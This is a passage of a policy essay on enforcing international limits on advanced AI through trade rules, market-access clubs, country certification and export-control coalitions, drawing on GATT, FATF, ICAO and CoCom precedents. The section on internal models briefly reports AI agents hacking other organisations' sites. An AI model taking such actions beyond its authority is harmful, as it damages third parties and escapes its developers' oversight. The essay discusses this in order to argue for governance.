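The record of catching up is good evidence about the period it comes from, when the leading developers sold access to their best models soon after finishing them and rivals could study them. A developer that kept its best system private, and used it mainly to build the next one, would leave rivals much less to copy. Nobody has yet observed a race in which AI does most of the research, and the earlier record probably cannot settle what would happen in one. Runaway growth also has physical limits, because even brilliant software depends on chips and power stations, which take time to build.

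So q, the chance that a lead is permanent, is probably low for the kind of lead seen so far and uncertain for the kind people worry about. Whether it is low enough to sustain a treaty depends on d. A government with d at 0.9 stays in the agreement as long as it puts q below about 44 per cent, but with d at 0.6 it leaves once q reaches 17 per cent. Officials who are convinced that the next two years will decide everything have both a low d and a high q, and no schedule of penalties borrowed from trade law would keep them in the agreement.

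### The security exception

Security exceptions are a further weakness of trade agreements that bears on AI. Article XXI of the GATT allows a member to take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to nuclear materials, or to the arms trade and other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military, or if the member takes it in time of war or "other emergency in international relations". The article also covers obligations under the United Nations Charter.

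The words "which it considers" have caused most of the trouble. If a government is the only judge of its own security, it can escape any obligation by citing security. The drafters saw this problem in 1947, and one of them warned against both a clause so tight that it forbade real security measures and one so broad that it covered commercial ones. For decades governments mostly avoided testing the clause. Sweden stretched it in 1975 by imposing quotas on imported shoes on the ground that an army needs a domestic footwear industry, but it dropped most of the quotas within two years.

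The first substantive ruling on Article XXI came in *Russia–Traffic in Transit* (2019). Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods traveling by road and rail to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia replied that the panel had nothing to decide because Russia had invoked Article XXI, and the United States, a third party in the case, agreed. The panel rejected this view. It held that the circumstances listed in the article are matters of fact, so a panel can check whether there is a war or an emergency. A member may define its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith, and the measure must have at least a plausible connection to those interests. Russia still won the case, because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 clearly amounted to an emergency.

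The United States did worse in December 2022, when panels ruled on complaints by China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye against the 25 per cent steel and 10 per cent aluminium tariffs that President Trump had imposed in 2018 on national security grounds. The American government cited a worldwide glut of metal. The panels held that an emergency in international relations must be at least comparable to war in gravity, and that the glut did not qualify. Later that month another panel rejected an American rule requiring goods from Hong Kong to carry a Chinese label. It accepted that tensions over Hong Kong were serious, but not that relations had come close to breaking down.

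Washington said it would not let the WTO review its security decisions, and in January 2023 it appealed these rulings into the void.

That same December, China filed its complaint about American controls on advanced chips. It argued that the United States was stretching the idea of national security to hold back a competitor, and that the controls broke the GATT's ban on restricting exports. The United States answered that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss national security. China did not request a panel, the next step in the dispute, over the following two years.

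China's case against the chip controls would have been harder than the steel case. The steel panels asked whether there was an emergency, but a government can also defend chip controls without one, as a restriction on goods that indirectly supply a military. The same chips are used to train models for armies and for online shops. Even if China had clearly won, the case would have ended in another appeal to a tribunal with no members.

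### Would such a clause swallow an AI agreement?

There is a strong case that a security exception would defeat the purpose of an agreement on advanced AI. Security is a side issue for most traded goods, but it is a main reason for having an AI agreement, so an exception for essential security interests would cover the conduct the agreement was meant to restrain. Requiring governments to invoke the exception in good faith would not narrow it much, because nearly every AI project has some plausible military use and officials would often sincerely believe their security claims. An outside tribunal would have to review a great power's judgement about its own defence, and the United States has rejected trade rulings that did this.

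However, the security exception has existed since 1947 without making the GATT's other rules meaningless. About 72 per cent of world trade in goods still moves on non-discriminatory terms, although governments now invoke security more often. A government that abuses the exception encourages its partners to do the same, so reciprocity restrains use of the exception just as it restrains tariffs. The rulings have also had some effect without enforcement. They distinguished between a war and a glut of steel as grounds for invoking the exception, and other governments can use that distinction when they decide whether to retaliate.

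But this defence depends on trade covering many goods. A government that abuses the exception over steel still wants its partners' good behaviour on thousands of other products. A narrow pact on AI development would cover only one subject, so a single use of the exception might end it.

One better option than copying Article XXI is to let a party invoke a security exception without proving anything, and let the other parties immediately withdraw something of equal value. Lester and Zhu proposed this kind of rebalancing for trade in 2019. No tribunal has to judge a state's motives, but the parties must agree on what counts as equal value, which is difficult for AI.

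Limits on AI development would probably work better with a right to withdraw and no security exception. A state that relies on an exception stays a member while it breaks the rule, and the others may argue for years about whether it was entitled to. Withdrawal has to be announced, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, requires three months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events behind the decision. At its recent growth rate, the world's AI compute increases by about a third in three months, so the remaining parties would have time to respond, provided they had kept the necessary staff and machines.

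## Market access conditional on safety standards

A trade agreement allows retaliation only against governments that signed it and broke its terms, so a state that wants to develop advanced AI without limits can avoid retaliation by not signing. Clubs are meant to address this problem. Their members trade freely with each other in some product and restrict that trade with outsiders until the outsiders meet the club's standard.

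Governments in a reciprocal agreement exchange the same kind of concession. Members of a club instead offer an outsider access to a market they would otherwise close, in return for changes to its domestic rules. They announce the penalty in advance and apply it to every outsider, so nobody has to win a dispute before it takes effect.

### When it pays to join

Suppose that losing the whole world market for its AI products would cost a state L a year, that the club's members make up a share s of that market, and that meeting the standard costs c a year. The state gains by joining when sL > c, or s > c/L. With L at 10 and c at 4, the club must cover more than 40 per cent of the market before the state has a commercial reason to join.

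Each new member increases the club's share of the market, which gives the countries still outside more reason to join, so membership can keep growing or stall. Suppose ten countries each make up a tenth of the market. The first joins whatever the others do, the second joins once the club covers a tenth, the third once it covers two tenths, and so on. All ten end up joining. If the third country instead waits for three tenths, the club stops at two members. So a club needs founders who would adopt the standard anyway, and a small difference in one country's reluctance can decide how far the standard spreads.

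### The Montreal Protocol and the climate club

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). A country outside the treaty could have kept making CFCs and sold them to everyone else. The parties therefore banned CFC imports from non-parties starting in 1990 and CFC exports to them starting in 1993. They soon extended the import ban to products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. Non-parties that could show they were complying with the treaty were exempt from the bans.

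The parties also considered banning imports of goods that were made with CFCs but did not contain them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. They dropped the idea in 1993 as impractical, because border inspectors could not tell by looking at a circuit board whether it had been cleaned with CFCs.

Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified it. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Scott Barrett gives much of the credit to its limits on trade with non-members, which made staying outside more costly as others joined. It's hard to say how much credit the limits deserve, because the parties rarely had to use them, substitutes were within reach, and India and China would not join without a fund to help poorer countries pay for the switch.

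In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus asked what penalty a similar club for carbon dioxide would need. In his model, 15 regions each decide whether to join. Members keep their domestic carbon price at or above a target and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus tried targets from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent.

Without a tariff, no region joined the club at any carbon price. At $25 a ton, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region. The $50 club needed a noticeably higher tariff, and at $100 most regions stayed out even when the tariff was 10 per cent. The penalty has to be large compared with the cost of membership, so a more ambitious club needs a larger penalty. An AI standard that required incident reports and outside tests might resemble the $25 club, but one that required frontier developers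 to slow down would be at least as hard to get countries to accept as the $100 club.

The model also assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, and Nordhaus wanted to change trade law to forbid retaliation. Governments have not tried his version of a climate club. The one the G7 founded in 2022 does not penalize outsiders.

### Blacklists in finance

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Trager recounts that it began in 1989 without a treaty, from a short paragraph in a G7 declaration. It has since grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards. Experts from other countries assess each country's laws and regulators, but they don't inspect its banks. A country with serious gaps usually has about a year to close them before it goes on the grey list, with a public plan of what it must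 fix. The worst cases go on the black list, which in 2025 included North Korea, Iran and Myanmar only.

Banks impose most of the penalties. A bank that mishandles a risky client can face billions in fines and lose the relationships it needs to clear dollars. Many banks therefore avoid blacklisted countries altogether, and grey-listed countries pay more and attract less investment.

The lists seem to change laws. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Julia Morse, 2019) finds that listed countries criminalised terrorist financing sooner than comparable unlisted countries. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) reports that the share of countries complying with FATF's 40 recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022.

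The cost of being listed is less certain. In an International Monetary Fund working paper on 89 emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimate that grey-listing cuts capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average. That is a very large effect, and some of it may come from the problems that got the country listed, although they tried to control for this. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) studied payment messages between banks and found that listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments, while the number they sent didn't change. They found little sign of an effect on trade.

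FATF has grey-listed sizeable economies such as Turkey, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but it has been more lenient with great powers. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States the lowest possible rating for failing to find out who owns American companies, yet the country was not put on the grey list or the black list. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine but did not list the country.

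### Audits in aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets safety standards for air travel and audits whether governments can enforce them. Its auditors look at a country's aviation laws, its licensing and how it resolves safety problems. They can declare a "significant safety concern", but ICAO doesn't ground airlines itself.

National regulators enforce the safety standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) by restricting access to their markets. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses for itself whether a country meets ICAO's standards and can keep that country's airlines out of the United States. It downgraded Mexico in May 2021, and Mexican airlines could not add US routes until it restored the rating in September 2023. China accepts foreign pilots' licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards.

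The audits come with help in fixing the problems they find. When ICAO found a serious problem in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its officials. Trager and colleagues note that the world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944 and 23 in 2019, although the number of passengers had grown many thousandfold. Aircraft also improved greatly over those 75 years, so the figures cannot show how much the audits contributed.

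### Certifying countries for AI

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, much as ICAO audits them. It would check that a country has written the international standards into law and can enforce them. The country's own regulator would inspect its companies. Governments worry that rivals will use inspections to steal secrets, and this arrangement would keep foreign inspectors out of laboratories. A small state could pay the organisation to do the monitoring for it.

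The plan includes a sample standard with three kinds of licence. Developers would need one for each model trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations and another for the company itself. Data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips would also need a licence, and their operators could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. GPT-4, the best-known model of 2023, probably used about twenty times the threshold for models, so the same threshold would cover many systems today. The plan expects regulators to adjust this threshold.

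Members would refuse AI products from uncertified countries, along with any goods whose supply chains included such AI. They could also refuse to export chips and other inputs to those countries. In a stricter version, a country would have to adopt these bans to get its own certificate. Punishing an offender usually takes political effort that each government would rather leave to others, but under the stricter version, a government that failed to punish would risk its own market access. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of one or two large markets could lead others to leave in turn.

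Proponents of making market access conditional on safety standards cite a 2022 review of treaty research by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects. The exceptions were mainly treaties about trade and finance. This is weak evidence that a safety treaty would work if it had a trade penalty attached, because governments may comply with trade treaties only because they want the trade.

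Trager's December 2026 article revives the plan, with FATF as the main model. Leaders could found the new body in months with a summit declaration. It could also act quickly, as FATF did when it adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its standards could ban the development of models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and could require outside monitoring and safety tests. AI systems that build their own successors with little human involvement would need strict supervision and a way to stop them. Trager sees little hope of a binding US-Chinese treaty on the pace of development, but he thinks both countries would probably join a standards body, especially if their trading partners did.

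SCSP, an American think tank focused on technology and national security, also proposes peer review of national regulators, with market consequences for countries that fail. Both governments and companies would vote, with governments together having twice the companies' weight. Each government's votes would depend on how many leading developers its country hosts, which would probably give the United States most of the government votes. That might persuade the United States to join, but other countries would have less reason to.

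An essay in Fortune (2026) argues that finance is a better analogy than nuclear arms control, because private companies build advanced AI on commercial infrastructure that already spans the world. This is right about who builds AI, but the incentives differ. Banks everywhere police their own customers because they need to keep their access to dollar clearing. A company offered a cheap AI service from an uncertified country has no similar reason to turn it down.

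PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a Project Syndicate commentary in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU states make access to their combined markets conditional on pre-release safety tests and independent audits. These countries would also share testing facilities and a system for monitoring incidents, and would agree on a common agenda before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

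The EU already applies its AI Act to foreign developers who sell in its market, and *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) reports fines of up to 7 per cent of turnover for prohibited practices. Developers that sign the accompanying code of practice must give regulators their safety evaluations on request. These conditions apply to companies, so a careful developer in a badly regulated country can still sell in Europe, which it could not do under country certification.

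### What happens when a country fails

Norland, an invented country, has one frontier developer and 2 per cent of the world's AI compute. Its law requires a licence to release a model but not to train one. The assessors report the gap, and Norland gets a year to close it. Its parliament does not change the law, so the member countries, which make up 60 per cent of the world market for AI services, impose the penalties.

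The members first order cloud platforms, app stores and payment companies to stop offering Norland's models. The developer loses $3 billion of the $5 billion a year it was earning abroad. Some users get around the block, and anyone who has already downloaded a Norland model keeps it. Goods designed with the model's help still enter, because customs officers can't tell which AI helped to design a car, just as they can't tell which solvent cleaned a circuit board. The ban on goods with uncertified AI in their supply chains would therefore depend on importers' own declarations.

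The members also stop selling chips to Norland. Its existing chips keep running, so little changes at first. But if the world's compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year while Norland's stays the same, Norland's share falls from 2 per cent to 0.6 per cent after one year and to less than 0.2 per cent after two. The developer can still rent machines in other countries, so the members have to cut off those rentals too.

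Say the chip ban costs Norland another $4 billion a year in lost growth, and meeting the standard would cost $2 billion. Norland gives in, requires licences for training and gets its certificate. The club has worked, but the developer kept training models without a licence for well over a year before Norland gave in. The assessors still don't know how the developer behaves inside its own laboratory.

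The result would be different for China. Chinese officials say publicly that the country has no interest in American chips, but Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics* reports that analysts privately admit Chinese AI companies would suffer greatly without them. But the United States already restricts sales of its best chips to China, and China has no reason to change its laws to avoid a penalty it will face anyway. Certification would tempt Beijing only if it led to chip sales, and Trager and colleagues describe a certificate as necessary for such exports but probably not sufficient.

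### Whether the members' markets matter enough

In all three precedents, the United States was a founder or early leader, and much of the penalty depended on access to its markets. It was a leading producer of CFCs, banks need its currency, and foreign airlines want to land at its airports. A club of middle powers would have to put pressure on the United States, and none of the precedents shows that this is possible.

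Middle powers start from a weak position. The United States and China hold most of the world's AI compute, and the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* reports that they released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024, against 13 from everyone else. The club it proposes would pool money to build AI in the middle powers, which suggests that it sees capability as more urgent than conditions on access. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* quotes a policy adviser at a meeting in Ottawa who thinks "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister called for a pause, and who proposed a coalition as the remedy.

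A club that refuses frontier AI also hurts its own members. Their companies would lose tools their competitors have, and their banks and hospitals might lose help defending against cyberattacks. Parties to the Montreal Protocol could buy substitutes for CFCs from each other, whereas middle powers make few substitutes for the leading models.

The United States could also retaliate, a possibility Nordhaus's model leaves out. The European Council on Foreign Relations points out that Washington has already used its technological lead to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain, one of its closest allies. It could also impose tariffs, as it recently did on Brazil.

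Still, the middle powers' markets give them some leverage. Trager and colleagues cite the EU's 2016 privacy law, which led Apple, Google, Facebook and Microsoft to change their policies and influenced regulation in at least 120 countries. American and Chinese developers also compete for the same foreign customers. If Chinese companies met the club's standard first, American companies would lose sales to their main rivals, and the Chinese government would worry about the reverse. This competition is probably the middle powers' best source of leverage, but it works only if the standard is cheap enough that one side would rather comply than give up the market.

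Governments have not yet shown that they would make market access conditional on safety standards. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes a joint statement in which 20 countries and the EU call for measures to control frontier models. The statement, led by Norway and Finland, contains no commitments. Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed it, but Britain didn't. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* finds that America's traditional partners, especially in Europe, have shifted their focus from new AI rules to economic growth.

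The middle powers would also have to combine quite different rules into one standard. Of the twenty jurisdictions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), ten govern general-purpose AI only through rules written for AI, while the rest draw on rules for particular sectors. Some may prefer to join a different club. China has announced a World AI Cooperation Organization with 38 countries, according to Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA*. The organization focuses on spreading AI to developing countries and so far isn't a trade bloc. But if its members kept buying uncertified AI, the share s in the calculation above would fall for every other club.

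### Laws on paper and conduct in laboratories

Trager thinks adoption of the standards would be easy to verify. American laws and executive orders are public, for example, so anyone could check whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents without sending inspectors. It would be harder to verify that the companies actually report them.

FATF has had this problem for years. It now scores countries on eleven outcomes as well as on their laws. Its 2022 review, the source of the 76 per cent figure, also found that 97 per cent of the countries assessed had low or moderate effectiveness in getting banks and other businesses to prevent money laundering, though many of them had passed the right laws. Nobody knows how much money criminals launder, so even the better scores are partly guesswork.

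Aviation shows that a respected regulator can fail too. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the checking to Boeing, and regulators elsewhere largely relied on its approval. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An audit of American aviation law would have found little wrong, but the crashes were public and investigators recovered the flight recorders. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash. By contrast, a failure inside an AI laboratory may leave no evidence that outsiders can see.

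AI regulators are also much weaker than aviation regulators. No federal law in the United States requires developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, and the main federal testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, against nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. In China, several agencies share responsibility for regulating AI, and some lack technical skill. Many of the best experts work at institutes that have no power to demand access to a company's models. Even with a good law, either country might be unable to tell whether its developers obeyed it.

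Assessors could demand evidence of enforcement. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that grades governments, reserves its two top grades on AI agents for countries where regulators have taken action. A country with only written policies gets a B at best. The rule is sensible, but governments could satisfy it with a few token cases against minor companies.

Private certificates are another option. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) suggests that accredited auditors could give regulators in different countries confidence in each other's oversight, and networks for recognising such auditors across borders already exist. But the main international certificate for AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, covers an organisation's procedures. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, it doesn't certify that any particular system is safe.

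Trager would add direct evidence to the legal review. The new body could collect data from the companies that supply computing power and sign information-sharing agreements with leading developers. These checks would help much more than reading statutes, but they would also revive the fear of espionage that certifying countries was supposed to reduce.

### Models that stay inside the company

Conditions on market access apply only to products that someone sells. The LaForge and Orr plan requires tests before release, so it would not cover a model that its developer never releases. But models can do harm before they go on sale. For example, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its internal models had also hacked other organisations' sites, according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. Developers can also put advanced AI to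 its most worrying use, building the next generation of AI, without selling it to anyone.

Country certification does better on this point, at least in principle, because its standard can cover training and internal use while the penalty falls on the country's exports or imports. A developer that hides its best model still wants to sell its second-best one and needs chips. The club can therefore punish conduct that takes place entirely within one country, just as the Montreal Protocol put pressure on countries that made CFCs only for their own use.

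The club still has to find out about the hidden model. Only the home regulator has access, and it may not want to look very hard if the model is the country's main advantage over its rivals. A developer could also decide that a sufficiently powerful internal system is worth more than all its foreign sales. In that case, L in the earlier calculation is too small to matter, and the club can put pressure on the developer only through chips.

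### Non-discrimination and technical standards

A club discriminates against non-members by design, which conflicts with a basic rule of the trading system. Under the GATT, a member that gives an advantage to one country's goods must give it to the same goods from all GATT members, and it must treat imports the same as domestic products once they enter its market. A similar agreement on services forbids favouring one member over another. The treaties allow exceptions for measures necessary to protect life and health, provided the government doesn't apply them as arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. They also contain a security exception, which the United States would certainly invoke for its own restrictions.

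The closest precedent for country certification is a 1989 US law that banned imports of shrimp caught in ways that drown sea turtles. To sell shrimp in the United States, a country needed a certificate that its fishing rules matched American ones. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained, and in 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the purpose of the ban but ruled against the way the United States applied it. The United States had negotiated seriously with some countries and not with others. It demanded that countries adopt essentially the American programme and took little account of their conditions. It also refused shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if the boats came from a country without a certificate.

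Washington then accepted programmes "comparable in effectiveness", offered talks to everyone and let in shipments of safely caught shrimp from uncertified countries. Malaysia complained again and lost in 2001. An AI club could make the same changes, but admitting careful developers from uncertified countries would weaken it, because their governments would have less reason to regulate the careless ones.

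Trager and colleagues expect AI restrictions to survive a legal challenge. They apply the WTO's test of necessity, which weighs the importance of the goal, how much the measure contributes to it, how severely the measure restricts trade, and whether a milder alternative is reasonably available. Protecting people from catastrophe is clearly an important goal, but it is harder to show that a restriction contributes to it if a certificate mainly proves that a law exists.

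They also rely on the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which lets governments set safety requirements for products and favours requirements based on international standards. But the agreement covers goods, while customers mostly buy advanced AI as an online service. In addition, the Appellate Body held in a 2012 ruling on dolphin-safe tuna labels that a standard-setting body counts as international only if it is open to all WTO members. Like-minded states could act faster and trust each other more in a small club, but the club's standards would not count as international.

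The WTO has no working Appellate Body, so a government that lost such a case could block the ruling by filing an appeal that no one can hear, and keep its restrictions. The rules still matter, since other governments are more likely to retaliate against a ban that looks like protectionism. An open body that helps poor countries comply, as ICAO does, would be easier to defend.

### AI clauses in existing trade agreements

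Governments have already put rules that affect AI into many trade agreements, though hardly any concern catastrophic risk. In *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs*, Sisto and van der Marel searched more than 430 preferential trade agreements (deals among a limited group of countries) concluded from 2000 to 2022 and found 537 AI-related provisions in 137 of them. Sixty per cent of these provisions are binding, meaning another party can take a breach to the agreement's dispute procedure.

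The term "AI-related" is used loosely here. The 22 types of provision include bans on customs duties for electronic transmissions, data protection, free movement of data, and protection for trade secrets and source code. The commitments on customs duties are all binding, but those on newer subjects, such as common standards and data sharing, are mostly promises to cooperate. Clauses that mention AI by name tend to be weaker still. In the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020, the parties only promise to "endeavour" to promote frameworks for safe and responsible AI.

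Sisto and van der Marel then estimated how the provisions affect trade, using a model that predicts trade between two countries while controlling for lasting features of each pair and for changes in each country over time. Deeper binding provisions were associated with about 13 per cent more trade in sectors that use a lot of AI, and non-binding ones with about 12 per cent more. The similarity is surprising because standard theory gives little weight to unenforceable promises. One explanation is that cooperation on standards saves companies money whether or not a court can enforce it. Another is that governments sign such clauses with partners whose digital trade they already expect to grow, and the controls may not fully account for this.

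The study also identifies AI-heavy sectors from a 2021 survey of European companies, which counted tools such as text mining and image recognition. Its findings have little bearing on frontier models and none on safety. Soft clauses may well help countries that want to trade with each other, but a club has to change the behaviour of a country that would rather not comply.

Binding trade clauses that protect source code could hinder a club that makes market access conditional on safety standards. The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement, forbids members to demand the source code of mass-market software from other members' companies as a condition for importing or selling it. The 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada extends the ban to algorithms. These clauses arose from concern that governments, particularly China's, would use safety reviews to obtain trade secrets.

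How far a ban on demanding source code blocks AI audits depends on what the auditor needs. Most safety tests involve giving a model questions or tasks and studying what it does, which requires no source code. Deeper audits may need the training code or the model weights. It is unclear whether weights count as source code or an algorithm, because the negotiators didn't have them in mind. The North American agreement lets regulators demand code for a specific investigation, inspection or examination, with safeguards against disclosure. This exception would cover an inquiry after an accident, but a standing rule that every foreign developer must hand over its code before release is harder to fit into it. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for a similar ban in WTO talks on digital trade, saying that it needed room to regulate.

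These clauses protect only foreign companies, so a government can still inspect the code of its own developers. Country certification would largely avoid the problem because the home regulator does the inspecting. The clauses would be a direct obstacle for middle powers that want to audit American models before allowing them into their markets. Canada, Japan, Australia and Mexico have all signed at least one agreement with such a clause.

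## Coalitions that withhold technology

Members of a club hope that outsiders will meet their standard and join, but members of a supplier coalition often want to deny certain buyers the technology permanently. Norland could get its chips back by changing its law. The Soviet Union had no such option during the Cold War, because Western governments objected to the buyer itself and would have refused it even with a certificate.

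### When a supplier has reason to refuse

Suppose a sale would earn a member country m and later do damage worth D to that country's own security. If no one else makes the product, the country should refuse whenever D is larger than m. But if the buyer has a probability r of getting it from someone else anyway, refusing prevents only part of the damage on average, and the country has reason to refuse only when

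(1 − r)D > m.

With D at 10 and m at 4, the country refuses as long as r is below 0.6. So a country that believes the others are cheating has a reason to cheat too, even if the belief is false. The company that makes the sale keeps the profit but, unlike its government, suffers hardly any of the damage, so it will sell unless the government finds out and punishes it.

### How CoCom worked

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, coordinated Western restrictions on sales to communist countries from 1950 to 1994. The US Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) describes an organisation with no treaty and probably no written agreement. Seven countries started it, and by 1953 it had 15 members, including Japan and West Germany. Its decisions had no legal force. The members kept its work secret, partly because attention from voters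 might have forced some governments to leave.

CoCom's separate lists of weapons and nuclear materials caused little argument. Most disputes were about a third list, of civilian goods with military uses, such as computers and jet engines. Members agreed not to sell some of these goods, to sell others only in limited quantities, and to watch how buyers used the rest. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and fell to 118 by mid-1958.

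A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item asked its own government, which could ask CoCom for an exception. Delegates met every week in Paris, and a single objection could block a sale. They approved most requests. In 1977 they considered 1,087 and rejected 31, and the United States objected in 30 of those cases. American companies were also the largest source of requests, mainly because they led the world in computers. Some other members suspected Washington of using the procedure to help its own exporters. A panel of the US National Academies looked for evidence of this in the 1980s and found none.

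A government that lost the vote could still go ahead by declaring a "national interest exception". Members did so only about 12 times in 30 years. More often they kept awkward cases away from the committee, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

At first, American aid held CoCom together. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion, more than three times the value of the region's trade with the East. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, yet CoCom lasted another four decades. Its members broadly agreed that the Soviet Union was a military threat. Their companies also watched each other, since none of them wanted a foreign competitor to win a sale by breaking the rules.

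The United States restricted exports more than its allies did, to its own disadvantage. It required foreign companies to get an American licence before reselling American goods, which the allies resented. In 1978 President Carter refused to let Sperry-Univac sell a computer to Tass, the Soviet news agency, and a French company eventually won the contract.

The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987) judged CoCom "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect". The panel considered the list of controlled goods too long to enforce. Adding or removing an item required unanimity, so a single government could keep an outdated item on the list while the others quietly stopped enforcing the ban. The panel was most concerned about sales to third countries, from which goods could reach the Soviet bloc.

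### The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

The Soviet navy needed smoother propellers to make its submarines quieter. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how the navy got the machines to make them. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, arranged to sell four computer-controlled milling machines to a Soviet trading organisation for $17.4 million. Each machine was two storeys high and weighed more than 220 tonnes.

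CoCom prohibited sales of machine tools that could move along three or more independent axes. Toshiba Machine's could move along nine, but the company told Japan's trade ministry that they had two and would go to a civilian plant. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computer controls and told the Norwegian government that they were for simpler machines. In a second deal, Toshiba Machine sold four smaller machines for $10.7 million and described them as drilling equipment. Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise* reported that an inquiry commissioned by its parent company, Toshiba, found that Toshiba Machine's president had told his export manager to do whatever it took to get the business.

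Neither ministry discovered the deception. By one account, an employee of the Japanese trading company that arranged the deal reported it to CoCom. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer's declassified recollection, records that the United States first raised the matter with Japan in 1986 and that Japan denied it. Japan rejected a second approach that December, relying on information from Toshiba. It admitted the breach in mid-1987, when Congress was already voting on sanctions against the companies. By then it was too late to prosecute anyone for selling the machines, but a Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives for parts and software they had sent later (Los Angeles Times, *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*).

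The sales brought in about $28 million. Estimates of the cost to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. Such a wide range suggests that nobody knew the true cost, but even the lowest estimate is far more than the companies earned.

The case was also less unusual than it first looked. Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reported that, of the governments involved, only West Germany's had cooperated with the investigation. According to The Christian Science Monitor, some Toshiba employees defended their sale by saying that other countries were breaking the rules too. In the terms used above, they thought r was high, and the police report suggests they had some reason to think so.

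Japan tightened its export controls after the scandal. The threat of losing American customers probably influenced this decision more than CoCom did, since CoCom had no penalties of its own.

### Two weaker arrangements

CoCom closed in March 1994, after the Soviet Union broke up. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has 42 members, who agree on lists of sensitive goods and tell each other about some of the sales they refuse. No member can veto another's exports. Russia is a member, but China isn't. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that Wassenaar works by consensus and that other members accuse Russia of blocking updates to the lists. Several members, including the United States, Britain and Japan, have responded by adopting similar national controls on new items such as quantum computers, without waiting for Russia's agreement.

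The Nuclear Suppliers Group began after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. It has no treaty either, and its 48 members also decide by consensus. But its members deny technology only to buyers that fail to meet certain conditions. Since 1992 the main condition has been that a country not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state must accept IAEA inspection of all its nuclear activities. Most countries can meet this condition, so the group works partly like a club. The Soviet Union was a founding member because, like the United States, it wanted to keep more countries from getting nuclear weapons.

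Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have made exceptions for strategic reasons. In 2008, after heavy American lobbying, they exempted India, which had never accepted inspection of all its facilities. China kept building reactors in Pakistan and claimed that an agreement made before it joined the group covered them. Smugglers have also evaded the controls. A network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, and had some parts made in Malaysia, which was not a member.

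### Who can withhold chips

The supply chain for AI chips looks well suited to a supplier coalition. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares it with the market for nuclear goods, where between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. Many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists the main companies.

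| Step | Leading suppliers | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD | United States |
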